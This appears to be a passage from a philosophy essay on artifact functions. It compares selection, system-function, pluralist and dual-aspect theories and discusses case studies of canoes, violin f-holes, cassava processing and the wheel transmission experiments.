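Ten rocks make 45 pairs, and if 15 of those pairs touch, the linkage is only 15/45, or about 0.33. But Roloff points out that three rocks that all touch one another have a linkage of 3/3, or 1, the maximum. Brandon Conley gets a similar result by putting the rocks in a machine that shakes them together.

Pierrick Bourrat proposes accepting that rocks have functions and treating them as an uninteresting case. Garson rejects this proposal by appealing to biologists' usage rather than to intuition. Biologists ascribe proper functions to organs and behaviour but not to rocks, clouds or hurricanes, and Garson argues that a definition that departs far from the usage it is meant to explain has probably picked out the wrong thing.

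Garson's 2024 revision concerns how the members of a population affect one another. Peter Schulte had suggested that they must compete, with one harming another's chances by the same behaviour that improves its own. This excludes rocks, since a hard rock gains nothing by grinding a soft one. Garson thinks this is nearly right, but it would count an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it as competing with the other animals there. He argues instead that individuals of the same type form a population if, by using a common resource, they help or hinder one another's use of it, and so affect one another's chances of surviving, lasting or reproducing. Two mice that run for the same food pellet qualify, and so do animals that cooperate to guard a water hole. Rocks in a shaker do not qualify, because they use no resource.

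The repair excludes the rocks, but it may not exclude every case that Garson wants to exclude. He mentions a machine, imagined by Kenneth Schaffner, that duplicates ball bearings. The machine copies any bearing that falls into its gaps, and smooth bearings happen to fall in more easily than rough ones, so most of the bearings are soon smooth. Garson uses this example against his opponents, because it shows that a copying requirement also gives functions to things that seem to have none. But if a bearing in a gap keeps another out, the gaps look like a common resource, and his own definition seems to give smoothness a function as well.

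Conley and Roloff both defend the copying requirement by arguing that Millikan can explain learning without Garson's account. Suppose an octopus learns to retreat from crabs because attacking one hurt. Its brain has an inherited mechanism for strengthening the connections that lead to successful behaviour, and this mechanism has a direct function. The mechanism produces the connection that makes the octopus retreat, so that connection has a derived function.

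Roloff published other objections before the 2024 repair. He argues that Garson cannot specify the right population, because two competing brain cells also compete with countless others. The repair limits the population to things of the same type that share a resource, but all the neurons in a brain share a blood supply, so this does not single out the two relevant cells. Roloff also argues that persistence explains less than copying does. Without copying, a trait cannot spread and becomes more common only as its rivals disappear. And because a whole individual survives with nearly all its features, persistence explains why that individual still exists, but not why it has one trait rather than another.

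Sober's toy weakens this last argument a little. Its balls do not reproduce, yet we can clearly distinguish the smallness that got them to the bottom from the greenness that came along with it. But the toy also supports Roloff, because shaking it explains why the balls at the bottom are small, but not why any particular ball is small. Roloff concludes that functions from persistence are at best a marginal case. The dispute matters most for things that change while remaining the same individual, such as a brain or, perhaps, a neural network in training. It matters much less for most tools, because people copy them.

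### Forks, phonographs and projectile points

Eaton applies the theory to artifacts by comparing their development to selective breeding. A breeder starts with animals that differ and lets only those with the traits she wants reproduce. Inventors, manufacturers and users select objects in much the same way. Variants arise by design or by chance, and manufacturers copy the ones people prefer. On Eaton's account, an artifact succeeds when some members of a society value what it does, whether or not its maker intended it to do that.

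Her main example is the table fork, which developed gradually. Knives were poor at holding meat still for carving and at lifting food out of a boiling pot, and one theory is that frustration with knives led people to make forks with two widely spaced prongs. Later forks had three and then four tines, which were better for carrying food to the mouth. People also use forks to whisk eggs and to test whether potatoes are done, but the fork's function is to spear food and carry it to the mouth, because people kept making forks as a result of earlier ones doing this.

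The phonograph changed faster. Manufacturers moved from cylinders to discs, tried hard rubber, shellac and celluloid before settling on vinyl, and experimented with several kinds of motor drive and pickup. They kept the changes that made the phonograph better at playing music at home, although Edison had wanted it mainly for other things. Artiga, who does not accept a pure selection theory, cites similar evidence from much earlier periods, in which archaeologists used the tools of evolutionary theory to model how the stone points of hunting weapons changed. People seem to have kept copying these points because they killed animals.

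Eaton grants that the analogy with breeding is limited, because artifacts cannot reproduce themselves, have no genes, and do not divide into species. These limits do not rule out direct functions in Millikan's sense. Her test for copying requires only that the later object would have been different if the earlier one had been different, and a parent, a potter or a factory can do the copying.

A more serious difficulty is that people can value an object for something it does not do. Artiga reports Beth Preston's example of the bug zapper, an electric trap that people buy to reduce the number of mosquitoes. Some evidence indicates that zappers are bad at this and may even increase the number of mosquitoes nearby. If so, reducing mosquitoes cannot be the past effect that explains why shops still sell zappers. They may sell because the crackling and the visible heap of dead insects reassure their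 owners. A selection theorist would then have to say that the function of zappers is to reassure people. This result is surprising but not obviously wrong, and it explains the product's success better than its advertised purpose does.

### Histories without an agreed theory

In *Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) grant that the history of technology looks like "continuous mass extinction", but they doubt that this gives artifacts their functions. They set out their main challenge in 2003. A selection theory of the heart can rely on evolutionary biology's detailed and widely accepted account of how traits vary, pass to offspring and spread, but no comparable theory explains how artifacts come to be as they are. Saying that an artifact's feature exists because of selection therefore leaves open who did the selecting, what counted as a copy and how much was due to deliberate design.

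A feature's function can depend on whose choices count as selection. W&T Avery preferred its redesigned shop scale because it had fewer parts and so was easier to assemble. Shopkeepers presumably chose the scale because it weighed things accurately. If the company's choice counts, the function of having fewer parts is to make assembly easier. If only the customers' choices count, having fewer parts may have no function, because customers could not tell the difference.

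A selection theorist can answer this in a particular case without a general theory of technology. She can say that both choices were real and that each explains a different feature of the scale. To do so, she needs a record of the alternatives and why people rejected them. That record may be impossible to recover for a medieval fork, but a company that logs every test and release of its software may leave a better one than we have for most animals.

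The other part of the challenge is that Houkes and Vermaas require any good theory to give the right functions to innovative artifacts, but a first prototype, such as Sundback's zipper, has no ancestors from which to get a direct function. Eaton replies that even the most novel inventions modify something older. Some twenty years before Edison's phonograph, there was a French device that recorded sound. But that device could not play the sound back, so the phonograph cannot have got its function of playing sound from it.

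Millikan has a better reply. The first zipper had a derived function, which it got from Sundback's intention to bind two edges of cloth. When manufacturers began to copy zippers because they worked, the copies also acquired a direct function, which was the same as the derived one. Amulets can also get derived functions from intentions, even though no amulet has ever worked. But Millikan's account then has the same problem as the simplest intentionalism. If an intention is enough, the mad designer's pile of matchsticks has the function of travelling in space. This conflicts with another of Houkes and Vermaas's requirements, that there be some support for ascribing a function.

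This reply also works only for effects that somebody intends. If a feature appears by accident and nobody has a purpose for it, it has neither a direct nor a derived function at first. Flattery that entered a language model this way would initially have no function. It could acquire a selected function only in later versions that had it because of what the flattery did in earlier ones.

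## Proper functions, system functions and theories that combine intention with selection

Flattery that enters a language model by accident may immediately contribute to how the product works, before it has any intended or selected function. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) proposed a notion of function that depends only on what a part contributes to the thing that contains it, not on why the part is there. Beth Preston later put this notion alongside selection theory, and Artiga has combined selection with intention.

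### What a part contributes to a system

Cummins thought that most philosophers were wrong to assume that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. He agreed that it does when somebody put the part there on purpose. If a visitor asks why a sundial has an upright piece, "because its shadow shows the time" is a good answer, since it gives the maker's reason. But suppose that a large fragment of stone fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic of the zodiac and stuck there, forming an accidental sundial that local people have used for centuries. Cummins was willing to say that the stone now has the function of casting a shadow, because standard use can confer a function, but it would be false to say that the stone is there because it casts a shadow.

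What the shadow does explain is how the whole arrangement can show the time. Cummins takes this to be the main use of functional language in science, and he builds his definition on it. A part *x* has the function of doing F in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of how *s* is able to do G, if:

- *x* is capable of doing F in *s*, and
- the analysis adequately explains the system's ability to do G, partly by appealing to *x*'s ability to do F.

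His simplest example is an assembly line. The line can make a finished product because each worker or machine can do one task and they do these tasks in a certain order. A worker may also whistle and warm the air, but her function on the line is only what she does that helps explain its output. If the line makes two products, she may have a function in making only one of them.

Philosophers now often use Preston's term for this, "system function". A laptop's fan has the system function of moving air, because moving air helps the laptop run for hours without overheating. A major advantage of this concept is that a thing needs no history to have a system function. Sundback's first zipper, if it worked, had the system function of binding cloth in the first garment that contained it. Similarly, if flattery helps a chat product keep its users, it has that system function even in the first version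 that flatters, whatever anybody intended.

System functions can also outlast the benefits that selection depends on. Cummins imagines that flying stops helping pigeons survive. He thinks biologists would still say that pigeons' wings are for flying as long as pigeons flew, because flight would still need explaining. Under a selection theory that considers only recent history, the wings would eventually lose that function.

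Cummins went further and denied that selection explains why organisms have the parts they have. Many single-celled animals in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps out excess water. Related species in the sea have one too, although their problem is the opposite. He concludes that what the vacuole does has no influence on whether it is there, and that the animal has it because its genes specify it. Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, answers that nothing has a single cause. If some ancestor would have died without the pumping, then the pumping helps explain why its descendants exist, and so why their vacuoles do. She seems right, but as she says herself, Cummins's mistake does not damage his definition, which was never meant to explain why a part is there.

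For artifacts, the two sides are closer than they look. In a footnote, Cummins describes the closest case he can imagine to a part being present because of what it does. A designer sees a similar part do something useful in a similar system, comes to believe this one will too, and puts it in. Cummins offers this as a limiting case, but it is an ordinary way for a manufacturer to choose a fan.

### Functions without failures

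Because system functions leave out history, they give no clear account of malfunction. The definition requires a part to be capable of doing its job. A fan with a seized bearing cannot move air, so it has no system function that it could fail to perform. Cummins knows that people say a device is for preventing accidents even when it can't prevent any. He treats this as talk about the designer's intentions and sets it aside, because brains and societies have no designers and because the real functions of some other things, such as complex computers, may differ from the intended ones.

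Millikan makes the same point with the weather. Clouds have the system function of producing rain in the cycle that refills lakes and rivers, but a cloud that drifts off without raining has not malfunctioned. Millikan warns against appealing to a wiring diagram to distinguish a seized laptop fan from such a cloud. The diagram that comes with a washing machine represents how the designers meant the machine to work, so anyone who uses it to identify a fault is relying on the designers' intentions.

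She argues that somebody has to choose the capacity, the conditions and the inputs before any part of a washing machine has a system function, and that the machine alone, without its designers, does not settle these choices. A washing machine cleans clothes, but it also rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room, and any of these effects could be the capacity to analyse. Its physical structure does not determine which inputs are normal either. Owners in the 1920s routinely poured in hot water from a bucket, while on a modern machine this would be a way of getting round a fault.

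Since anyone can choose which capacity to analyse, parts may end up with far too many functions. Cummins raises this worry himself. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, these sounds combine into a general circulatory noise, and the heart makes that noise throb, but he does not want it to follow that the heart is for throbbing. He answers that an analysis is more worth giving the simpler the parts' abilities are than the whole's, the more the two differ in kind, and the more organisation it takes to produce the whole's ability from the parts'. Explaining a large noise by small noises does badly on all these counts. Explaining the delivery of food and oxygen partly by the heart's pumping does much better. Cummins admits that these criteria give no sharp line, only "a case of more-or-less".

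That deals with the throb, but a less trivial analysis can still give a function to a side effect. Suppose the hum of forty laptop fans masks conversation in an open-plan office and so helps people to concentrate. Concentration is nothing like humming, so the link between them needs explaining. The hum then has a system function, and Cummins could accept this, since he allows that heart sounds might have a psychological function. But nobody could return a quiet laptop under warranty as defective, because a system function explains how something works without setting a standard for how it ought to work.

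### Preston's pluralism

In a 1998 essay, "Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?", Preston argued that philosophers should keep both notions of function. An artifact can have a proper function, which comes from a history of reproduction, as in Millikan's account of direct functions, and system functions, which come from what it is doing now. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on artifacts uses the example of plates, which have the proper function of holding food but also work well as saucers for potted plants or, in a stack, for pressing water out of tofu.

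For Preston, a use becomes a proper function when its success leads to copying. In a passage that Bamford quotes, Preston writes that "if the new artifact is successful it will be reproduced", and that for artifacts this history consists of manufacture and sale. A use of a plate can gradually become a proper function.

Suppose that Ana puts an old dinner plate under a dripping flowerpot. The plate now has the system function of catching water, because that is how it helps keep her windowsill dry. Its proper function is still to hold food. If water leaks through a crack, Ana has chosen a poor saucer, but the leak is not a malfunction, because catching water is not the plate's proper function.

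Her neighbours copy the idea, and after a few years a third of the households in town keep plates under their plants. This is now a standard use. But the households are using old plates, and the local pottery makes new ones for the same reason as before, so the plates' proper function has not changed.

Then people begin to buy plates for their plants. Of the 1,000 plain brown plates that the pottery sells in a year, 300 go under flowerpots, and without those sales the potter would drop the pattern. Catching water now helps to explain why new brown plates are made, so it is a second proper function, even if the potter believes that all his customers eat off them. Five plates in 1,000 would presumably have made no difference to his decision, but there is no exact number at which the function begins.

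Eventually the potter finds out. He gives the brown plates a deeper rim and stops using a food-safe glaze. From then on people buy them only for plants, the pottery makes them only because they catch water, and a customer whose plate leaks can ask for her money back. Someone might still rest a sandwich on one, but holding food would be only a system function.

Preston does not deny that at every stage somebody intended a plate to catch water, but she holds that such intentions help to carry out the process without being the source of the function. The intentions also depend on culture, because people can think of putting plates under potted plants only in a culture that has both. She concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the purpose or the proper function came first. This explains well where Ana's idea came from, but it does not show that her intention confers no function. A person's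 will, for example, determines who inherits her house even though she learned from her society what a will is.

Bamford disputes the link between success and copying. A supervised injecting facility in Sydney may have saved lives for two decades without Australia opening another like it, while prisons multiplied in the nineteenth century although they failed to reform their inmates. These cases count against the claim that success is always reproduced, but a selection theorist needs only the weaker claim that past success is sometimes part of the reason people copy something. Bamford's example of a carpenter's rule is harder for the theorist to answer. If a country is about to go metric, makers will not keep producing imperial rules just because they have worked well for a century. Makers copy what they expect to be useful, and they treat past success as evidence of future usefulness.

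### The argument over prototypes

Millikan has no objection to two notions of function. In *Biofunctions* she calls Cummins's sense "equally legitimate" and complains that other writers keep treating her as his opponent. Her disagreement with Preston is about derived proper functions, which an artifact gets from its maker's intention. Preston accepts direct proper functions but rejects derived ones, which implies that a truly new artifact has no proper function. Millikan is among the many who, as Bamford reports, find this deeply counter-intuitive, and she lists Preston's essay among the works that overlook or misunderstand derived functions.

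Preston answers that derived functions arbitrarily favour designers over users, and that very few inventions are new in the required sense. Most are small changes to something that already exists, and she counts an item with minor changes as a copy, so an improved can opener inherits its function from older can openers. For the rare invention with no such ancestors, she appeals to system functions. A prototype can opener that works has the system function of opening cans in a culture that stores food in them, but a prototype that does not work has no function.

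Bamford replies that a can opener might work well while the cans do not, perhaps because they dent too easily to be useful. The opener would then lose its system function, although nothing is wrong with it. He suspects that when Preston says prototypes "work", she is relying on what their designers meant them to do. Preston could answer that the opener keeps its capacity and would regain its function with firmer cans. A zipper prototype that jams is harder for her to explain. Sundback tries to repair it, and he needs a standard to repair it to. She would have to say that this standard belongs to Sundback's project and not to the zipper.

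Her charge that derived functions are arbitrary is only half right. Millikan applies them to organisms as well as to designed objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives her example of a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever been. The shade has no history of selection, but the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings, so this brown has the derived function of hiding the chameleon. Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that even Garson, who rejects Millikan's requirement of copying, concedes that derived functions might account for novel traits. But the rule does treat makers and users differently, because a potter's intention produces a plate and Ana's only moves one.

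In *Of marigold beer* (2003), Preston countered that intentionalist theories fail one of the demands that Houkes and Vermaas make of a theory of function, and that theirs fails it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a difficulty that all such theories face. People use whatever is to hand, so if every function comes from an intention, something about the intentions has to explain why plates are for food and catching water is only an incidental use. The use-plan theory offers the social standing of the designer's plan as a possible explanation.

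Amulets are a harder problem for Preston's theory than prototypes. At first she accepted that it gives the nazar amulet no function of warding off the evil eye. In 2013 she revised her definition so that a kind of artifact can have a proper function that it inherently cannot perform. Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, argues that the new definition cannot support the idea that the item is supposed to do anything, and that it conflicts with her own account of how copies of new prototypes get their functions. He prefers her earlier position. The revision does seem to give up a good deal, since no nazar has ever warded off the evil eye and that effect therefore cannot explain why people keep making them. Their belief in the effect might explain it, but that would bring the theory closer to intentionalism.

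### Artiga's dual-aspect theory

The nazar is easy for intentionalists and the totem pole is easy for selection theorists. Artiga therefore builds a theory out of both. On his dual-aspect theory, an effect F is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if and only if:

1. The artifact belongs to a type whose members people have reproduced partly because they did F.
2. Some agent with control over the artifact designs it, makes it or intends to use it for F.

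An effect that meets just one of these conditions is still a function, but a marginal one, and an effect that meets neither is not a function. Artiga compares this with the way people classify birds. A typical bird flies, and a penguin is still a bird, though not a central example. He places four objects on a graph with a scale for each condition, and they fall into four different regions:

| | People do not reproduce it for this effect | People reproduce it for this effect |
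|---|---|---|
| **Someone in control intends the effect** | Amulet: protecting its wearer from the evil eye | Hammer: driving nails |
| **Nobody intends the effect** | Rock: blocking the wind | Totem pole: strengthening cooperation in the group |

The scales allow for cases in between. Spencer Silver, who invented the adhesive on Post-it notes, was trying to make a very strong glue. The notes score low on the inventor's intention, but users want them for what they do, and manufacturers make them for the same reason.

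Artiga thinks that marginal functions explain less. You can work out a good deal about the shape of umbrellas if you know they are for keeping off rain, but knowing that a seashell serves as a horn only helps you explain why it is on the shelf, not why it is a spiral. He says the same of amulets, but less convincingly, since the nazar looks like an eye, and presumably this has something to do with the evil eye. Totem poles are marginal for another reason. The people who make and use them don't know about the effect, whereas people normally know what their tools are for.

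Artiga's reproduction condition is weaker than Millikan's because it does not require rivals. He thinks that his umbrella would have the same function even if it were the only model that had ever existed. That is plausible for umbrellas, but without rivals to compare, it may be impossible to tell a useful feature from one that merely accompanies it.

"Reproduced" may also be too narrow a word. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, discusses footpaths that nobody planned. Walkers choose the path because it is smooth and clear, and their feet keep it that way, though they intend only to get somewhere. The path lasts because it makes walking easier, without anyone copying it. Artiga writes in a footnote that latent functions typically explain why an item or practice "has been maintained". Making walking easier is a paradigm function of the path if maintenance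 is enough, but a marginal one if copying is required.

### What counts as control

The control condition is meant to exclude idle wishes like the one about the Eiffel Tower. An agent has control if she can manipulate the object or intervene on it. Artiga understands this very broadly, to include making, altering or moving a thing, and also deliberately leaving it alone, like the gardener who spares the plants that irritate his neighbour.

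An omission can amount to an intention. Suppose the owner of a squeaking gate notices that the squeak warns her of visitors. She has a can of oil but leaves the hinge dry because she likes the warning. The squeak began as a defect, but it now has the marginal function of announcing visitors. It would not have this function if she had never connected the noise with visitors, or if she meant to oil the hinge but kept forgetting. It would also lack the function if the gate belonged to a landlord who forbade her to touch it, at least if the landlord didn't know about the squeak. If a manufacturer later began copying squeaky hinges because customers valued the warning, announcing visitors would become a paradigm function of the copies.

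### Whether the theory unites the two accounts

Artiga criticises Preston for multiplying functions. On her theory, a hammer has two functions with the same content, because driving nails is both its proper function and its system function. He makes a similar complaint about Millikan's theory, on which keeping off rain is both a direct and a derived function of an umbrella. On his own theory, the hammer and the umbrella each have a single function that scores well on two scales.

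This may not improve much on Preston's theory, because if either condition is enough for a function, both theories contain an "or". Artiga would reply that a concept can have several dimensions and still be one concept, as the concept of a bird does. The difference hardly matters for hammers. It matters more for the bug zapper, if people buy it to reduce mosquitoes and it stays on sale because the crackling reassures them. The zapper then seems to have two marginal functions and no paradigm one. If it crackles loudly but kills no mosquitoes, it performs one function and fails at the other, and the theory offers no way to decide whether the success or the failure counts for more.

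Artiga rejects a simpler way to unite the two accounts, on which a thing's function is whatever effect explains its existence, because it counts too many effects as functions. In an example of Boorse's, a hornet's buzzing frightens a farmer out of killing it. The hornet still exists because it buzzed, but frightening that farmer is not the function of its buzzing. The proposal also excludes the seashell horn's function, since the sounds the horn makes do not explain why the shell exists.

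Houkes and Vermaas would object that Artiga's theory is too generous, because they require some support for any claim about what an object can do. Without that requirement, a tea bag could be for flying to the moon. Artiga answers with the example of Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy made from duck liver and heart at a dilution of one part in 10<sup>400</sup>. Scientists who complain that it does not treat illness assume that it is for treating illness. He adds that few people ever intend to fly to the moon in a tea bag, so absurd functions will be rare, and that anyone who wants the extra requirement can add it to the intention condition. The example is strong because the remedy's makers and patients agree about its purpose. It is less helpful for the case of a lone designer's matchstick spacecraft, which on Artiga's theory still has the marginal function of travelling in space.

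### Verdicts on the test cases

The table compares the four theories on the examples so far. "Intention" is the simplest version, on which the purpose of any designer, maker or user is enough to give something a function. "Selection" covers only direct functions. If derived functions were included, Millikan's theory would also give functions to both zippers, the nazar and the matchstick spacecraft. The verdicts on the totem pole depend on the assumption that people keep making such poles because of their effect on the group.

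| Object and effect | Intention | Selection | Preston's pluralism | Dual-aspect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer: driving nails | Function | Function | Proper and system function | Paradigm function |
| Laptop fan: humming | None | None | System function at most | None |
| First zipper, working: binding cloth | Function | None | System function | Marginal function |
| Zipper prototype that jams: binding cloth | Function | None | None | Marginal function |
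| Nazar: warding off the evil eye | Function | None | None at first; proper function under the 2013 definition | Marginal function |
| Matchstick spacecraft: space travel | Function | None | None | Marginal function |
| Totem pole: strengthening the group | None | Function | Proper and system function | Marginal function |
| Ana's old plate: catching water | Function | None | System function | Marginal function |
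| Belt buckle: stopping a bullet | None | None | System function at most | None |
| Rock: blocking the wind | None | None | System function at most | None |

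## Artifact features that persist because they work, though nobody knows why

The totem pole is the only example in that comparison that has a function under a selection theory but none under intentionalism, and it is hypothetical. Boats, violins and food preparation are better documented. People have copied them for generations, and they have features that seem to help them work in ways the makers may not have known about.

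In 1908 the French philosopher Alain (Émile-Auguste Chartier) described how features that work could persist without anyone knowing why. Every boat is copied from another boat, he wrote, and a very badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. He concluded that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats," as translated in Rogers and Ehrlich's *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (2008).

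Suppose that a village has 100 canoes, and that 10 of them happen to have a tighter lashing between the hull and the outrigger. Each season the sea sinks 10% of the tightly lashed canoes and 30% of the others. The builders replace the losses by copying whatever is still afloat, with no preference for either lashing. After one season, 9 tight and 63 loose canoes remain, so the tight share has risen from 10% to 12.5%, and the replacements keep it there. Every further season multiplies the ratio of tight to loose by the same amount:

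tight ÷ loose after *n* seasons = (10 ÷ 90) × (0.9 ÷ 0.7)<sup>*n*</sup>

About 58 canoes in 100 have the tight lashing after 10 seasons, and about 94 after 20, though nobody has compared lashings or wondered what they do. The process requires only that canoes differ, that builders copy the differences, and that the differences affect which canoes are lost. Under Millikan's definition, the tightness of the later lashings has the function of keeping canoes afloat, whatever the builders believe.

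### Polynesian canoes

Rogers and Ehrlich looked for traces of this process in Polynesia, which one cultural group began to settle 2,500 to 3,000 years ago and then spread into fairly isolated societies. Using a survey published in the 1930s, they recorded which of 134 canoe design traits were present in each of ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. They classed 96 traits as functional because these might affect whether a crew survived a voyage. These include how builders attached the outrigger and how they sewed planks to the hull with coconut fibre. The other 38 were symbolic, such as painted paddles, shell inlay and carved figureheads.

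For each pair of island groups, they then calculated a distance:

*distance* = traits found in only one of the two groups ÷ traits found in at least one

If two groups have 40 functional traits between them and share 30, their functional distance is 10/40, or 0.25. The distances were generally smaller for functional traits than for symbolic ones, which suggests that functional traits changed more slowly. To test whether chance could explain this difference, Rogers and Ehrlich randomly shuffled the traits into sets of 96 and 38. Only 56 of 10,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

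Rogers and Ehrlich conclude that selection mostly worked by weeding out harmful changes to canoe designs. This is plausible, since simulations suggest that perhaps half of the people who set out on long voyages died. But Rogers and Ehrlich acknowledge that careful builders who refused to alter a good design would leave the same pattern. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* likewise notes that selection on canoe structure is hard to separate from biases in what people pass on.

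The decorations are also a poor baseline for how fast canoe traits change without selection, because islanders may have made their canoes look different on purpose, to mark who they were. Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009), in *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, think that decorative traits were probably under cultural selection for rapid divergence. If so, part of the gap between the decorative and functional rates of change reflects selection on the decorations, and the gap overstates how strongly selection preserved the functional traits.

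The result is also an average over 96 traits, so it does not show that any particular trait had a function. For example, outrigger attachments varied greatly, and Rogers and Ehrlich say the differences may have suited different waves or may only have reflected the available materials. They say nobody has preserved the knowledge needed to tell which.

### Violin sound holes

With violins, it was people who did the sorting, presumably by ear. Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, studied the openings in the top of the instrument that let sound out. They were interested in the violin's lowest resonance, at which air moves in and out of these holes and strengthens the low notes. The flow is concentrated at the edge of a hole, and the middle contributes little. Nia and colleagues proved that a hole's conductance *C*, which measures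 how readily air flows through it, is proportional to the length of its edge *L*, and they estimated how the radiated power *W* depends on conductance:

*C* = α*L*  and  *W* ∝ *C*<sup>1.7</sup>

The factor α depends on the shape of the hole. Tenth-century fiddles had round holes. Over the following centuries, makers moved through half-circles and C-shapes to the slender f-shaped holes of the classical violin. For the same hole area, this tripled the edge length and raised conductance by about half. Since 1.5<sup>1.7</sup> is about 2, the power roughly doubled.

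Nia and colleagues then measured 470 surviving violins from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops in Cremona. Between 1560 and 1745, the f-holes became about 30% longer and the estimated power rose by about 60%. They calculated the power by applying the acoustic model to the instruments' dimensions, not from recordings, but the model predicts the resonance frequencies of real Cremonese violins well.

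Did anybody plan this? Nia and colleagues argue that copying errors could have supplied all the variation. They compare the actual rate of change with the rate that would result if makers always copied the best of a few instruments that differed only by accident:

*threshold rate* = (expected maximum among *N* instruments − average) ÷ time between generations

Suppose a maker aims for a 70-millimetre hole, and his errors have a standard deviation of half a millimetre. If he makes two violins, the longer hole will exceed the average by about 0.28 millimetres. Nia and colleagues assume ten generations of copying a year, so always copying the violin with the longer hole would add 2.8 millimetres a year. The real holes lengthened by only about 0.1 millimetres a year, so even a slight tendency to copy the more powerful instrument would have been enough to produce the change.

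This shows that the makers didn't need foresight, though they may have had it, because small deliberate changes would look the same. The margin also depends on the assumed pace of copying. In my example, one generation every five years would yield only about 0.06 millimetres a year, which is too slow. Nicholas Makris, who worked on the study, told MIT in *Power Efficiency in the Violin* that the makers must have recognised the better instruments, but that "we can't say" whether they understood that the holes should be more slender.

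In the early 1800s, Félix Savart and François Chanot started from theories and designed violins with radically different sound holes, whose edges were 34% and 30% shorter than those of classical f-holes. By the model's estimate, these violins radiated 23% and 17% less power, and neither design succeeded. Lute makers carved intricate rosettes inside a round hole, but a rosette changes the power by only about 10% if the outer edge stays the same length, so it probably persisted for its looks.

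### Cassava and the taste of bread

Some varieties of cassava, a starchy root, contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. The Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon make them safe through a process that takes up about a quarter of a woman's day. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this a leading example of a practice that works although the people who follow it can't tell why. He told Nautilus, in *The secret of our evolutionary success is faith*, that the steps are "causally opaque", meaning that a learner can't readily work out what each one does.

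Mercier and Morin explain in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that the steps of cassava processing up to and including boiling remove most of the cyanide. Anyone can notice the results, because the food becomes less bitter and does not make people violently ill. Henrich's argument depends on the last step, in which the women leave the boiled cassava to rest for a few days. This removes a residue that could cause goitre or nerve damage over many years. Few people would connect such an illness with a meal, and since the process works, there are few cases to learn from. Henrich concludes that people have evolved to trust tradition over their own experience.

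Mercier and Morin suspected a simpler reason and wrote to Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich had used. She replied that resting makes the bread taste more like sourdough and improves its texture, that people prefer it that way, and that they often comment on how well a woman makes bread. She added that the last steps take time but little effort. Mercier and Morin admit that the preference may come from tradition, since people tend to like the food they grew up with. They propose giving people from several cultures bread made both ways.

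If Tukanoans kept resting their cassava only because it tasted better, the selected function of resting is to improve the bread, and protecting people from slow poisoning is an accidental benefit. For protection to be a selected function too, it must have helped keep the practice going, for instance because healthier families had more children to teach or attracted more imitators. Resting could have both selected functions. The fact that it removes cyanide is not enough to show why people kept doing it.

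### The wheel experiment

In historical cases, it is uncertain what the makers understood. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that let them test this directly. They built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked students in Lille to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each weight had 12 possible positions, giving 12<sup>4</sup>, or 20,736, arrangements.

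Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, while weights farther out at the top and right help it start. The fastest arrangement is a compromise between the two.

The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next student. Each student's pay depended partly on how well the next one did. Afterwards each student saw ten pairs of wheels and had to judge which wheel would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. Five pairs tested the effect of moving weights towards the axle, and the other five the effect of an off-centre balance.

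Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the increase covered roughly 70% of the gap between the first generation's average and the maximum. The average test score barely changed, from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47.

In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a theory of the wheel for their successors. Speeds rose at a similar rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about keeping weights near the axle, 17 got one about balance, 6 got one that covered both, and 18 got one that was irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about just one of these factors did better on test questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. They had mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they had little chance to see what else mattered.

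Olivier Morin, who also questioned the cassava story, praised the experiment but told Scientific American, in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that imperfect understanding is still some understanding. The students tended to avoid arrangements that slowed the wheel down rather than choosing at random, and Derex and his colleagues agree that such hunches probably sped up the improvement.

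François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon raised a more damaging objection, which he recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. The Lille test offered "no difference" as one of three answers, but it was never the right one. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often could have lost up to a third of the marks by choosing it. His group rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. In this experiment, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

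In a further experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. The wheels and the understanding still improved, and the solutions grew more alike over the generations. If people only copied, the damaged information should have prevented these results. Osiurak's group concludes that people reconstruct what is missing through technical reasoning, an ability to think about how physical things behave.

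In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, a third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) in Gothenburg, ran the experiment with 90 participants. They dropped the "no difference" option and also graded the theories participants wrote. Scores on the wheel-pair test rose slightly but did not correlate with wheel speed. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test measured the wrong skill, since participants had practised building wheels, not comparing pictures of them.

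The original claim that participants' understanding did not improve now looks doubtful. But neither set of critics found that participants had to understand the wheel fully before it could improve, and selection can work even when people partly understand an artifact. The same seems true outside the laboratory. The Hadza of Tanzania depend on bows for hunting, and according to *Cultural evolution* (2021), a study of their knowledge of bow design suggests that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

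### Intending the whole but not the part

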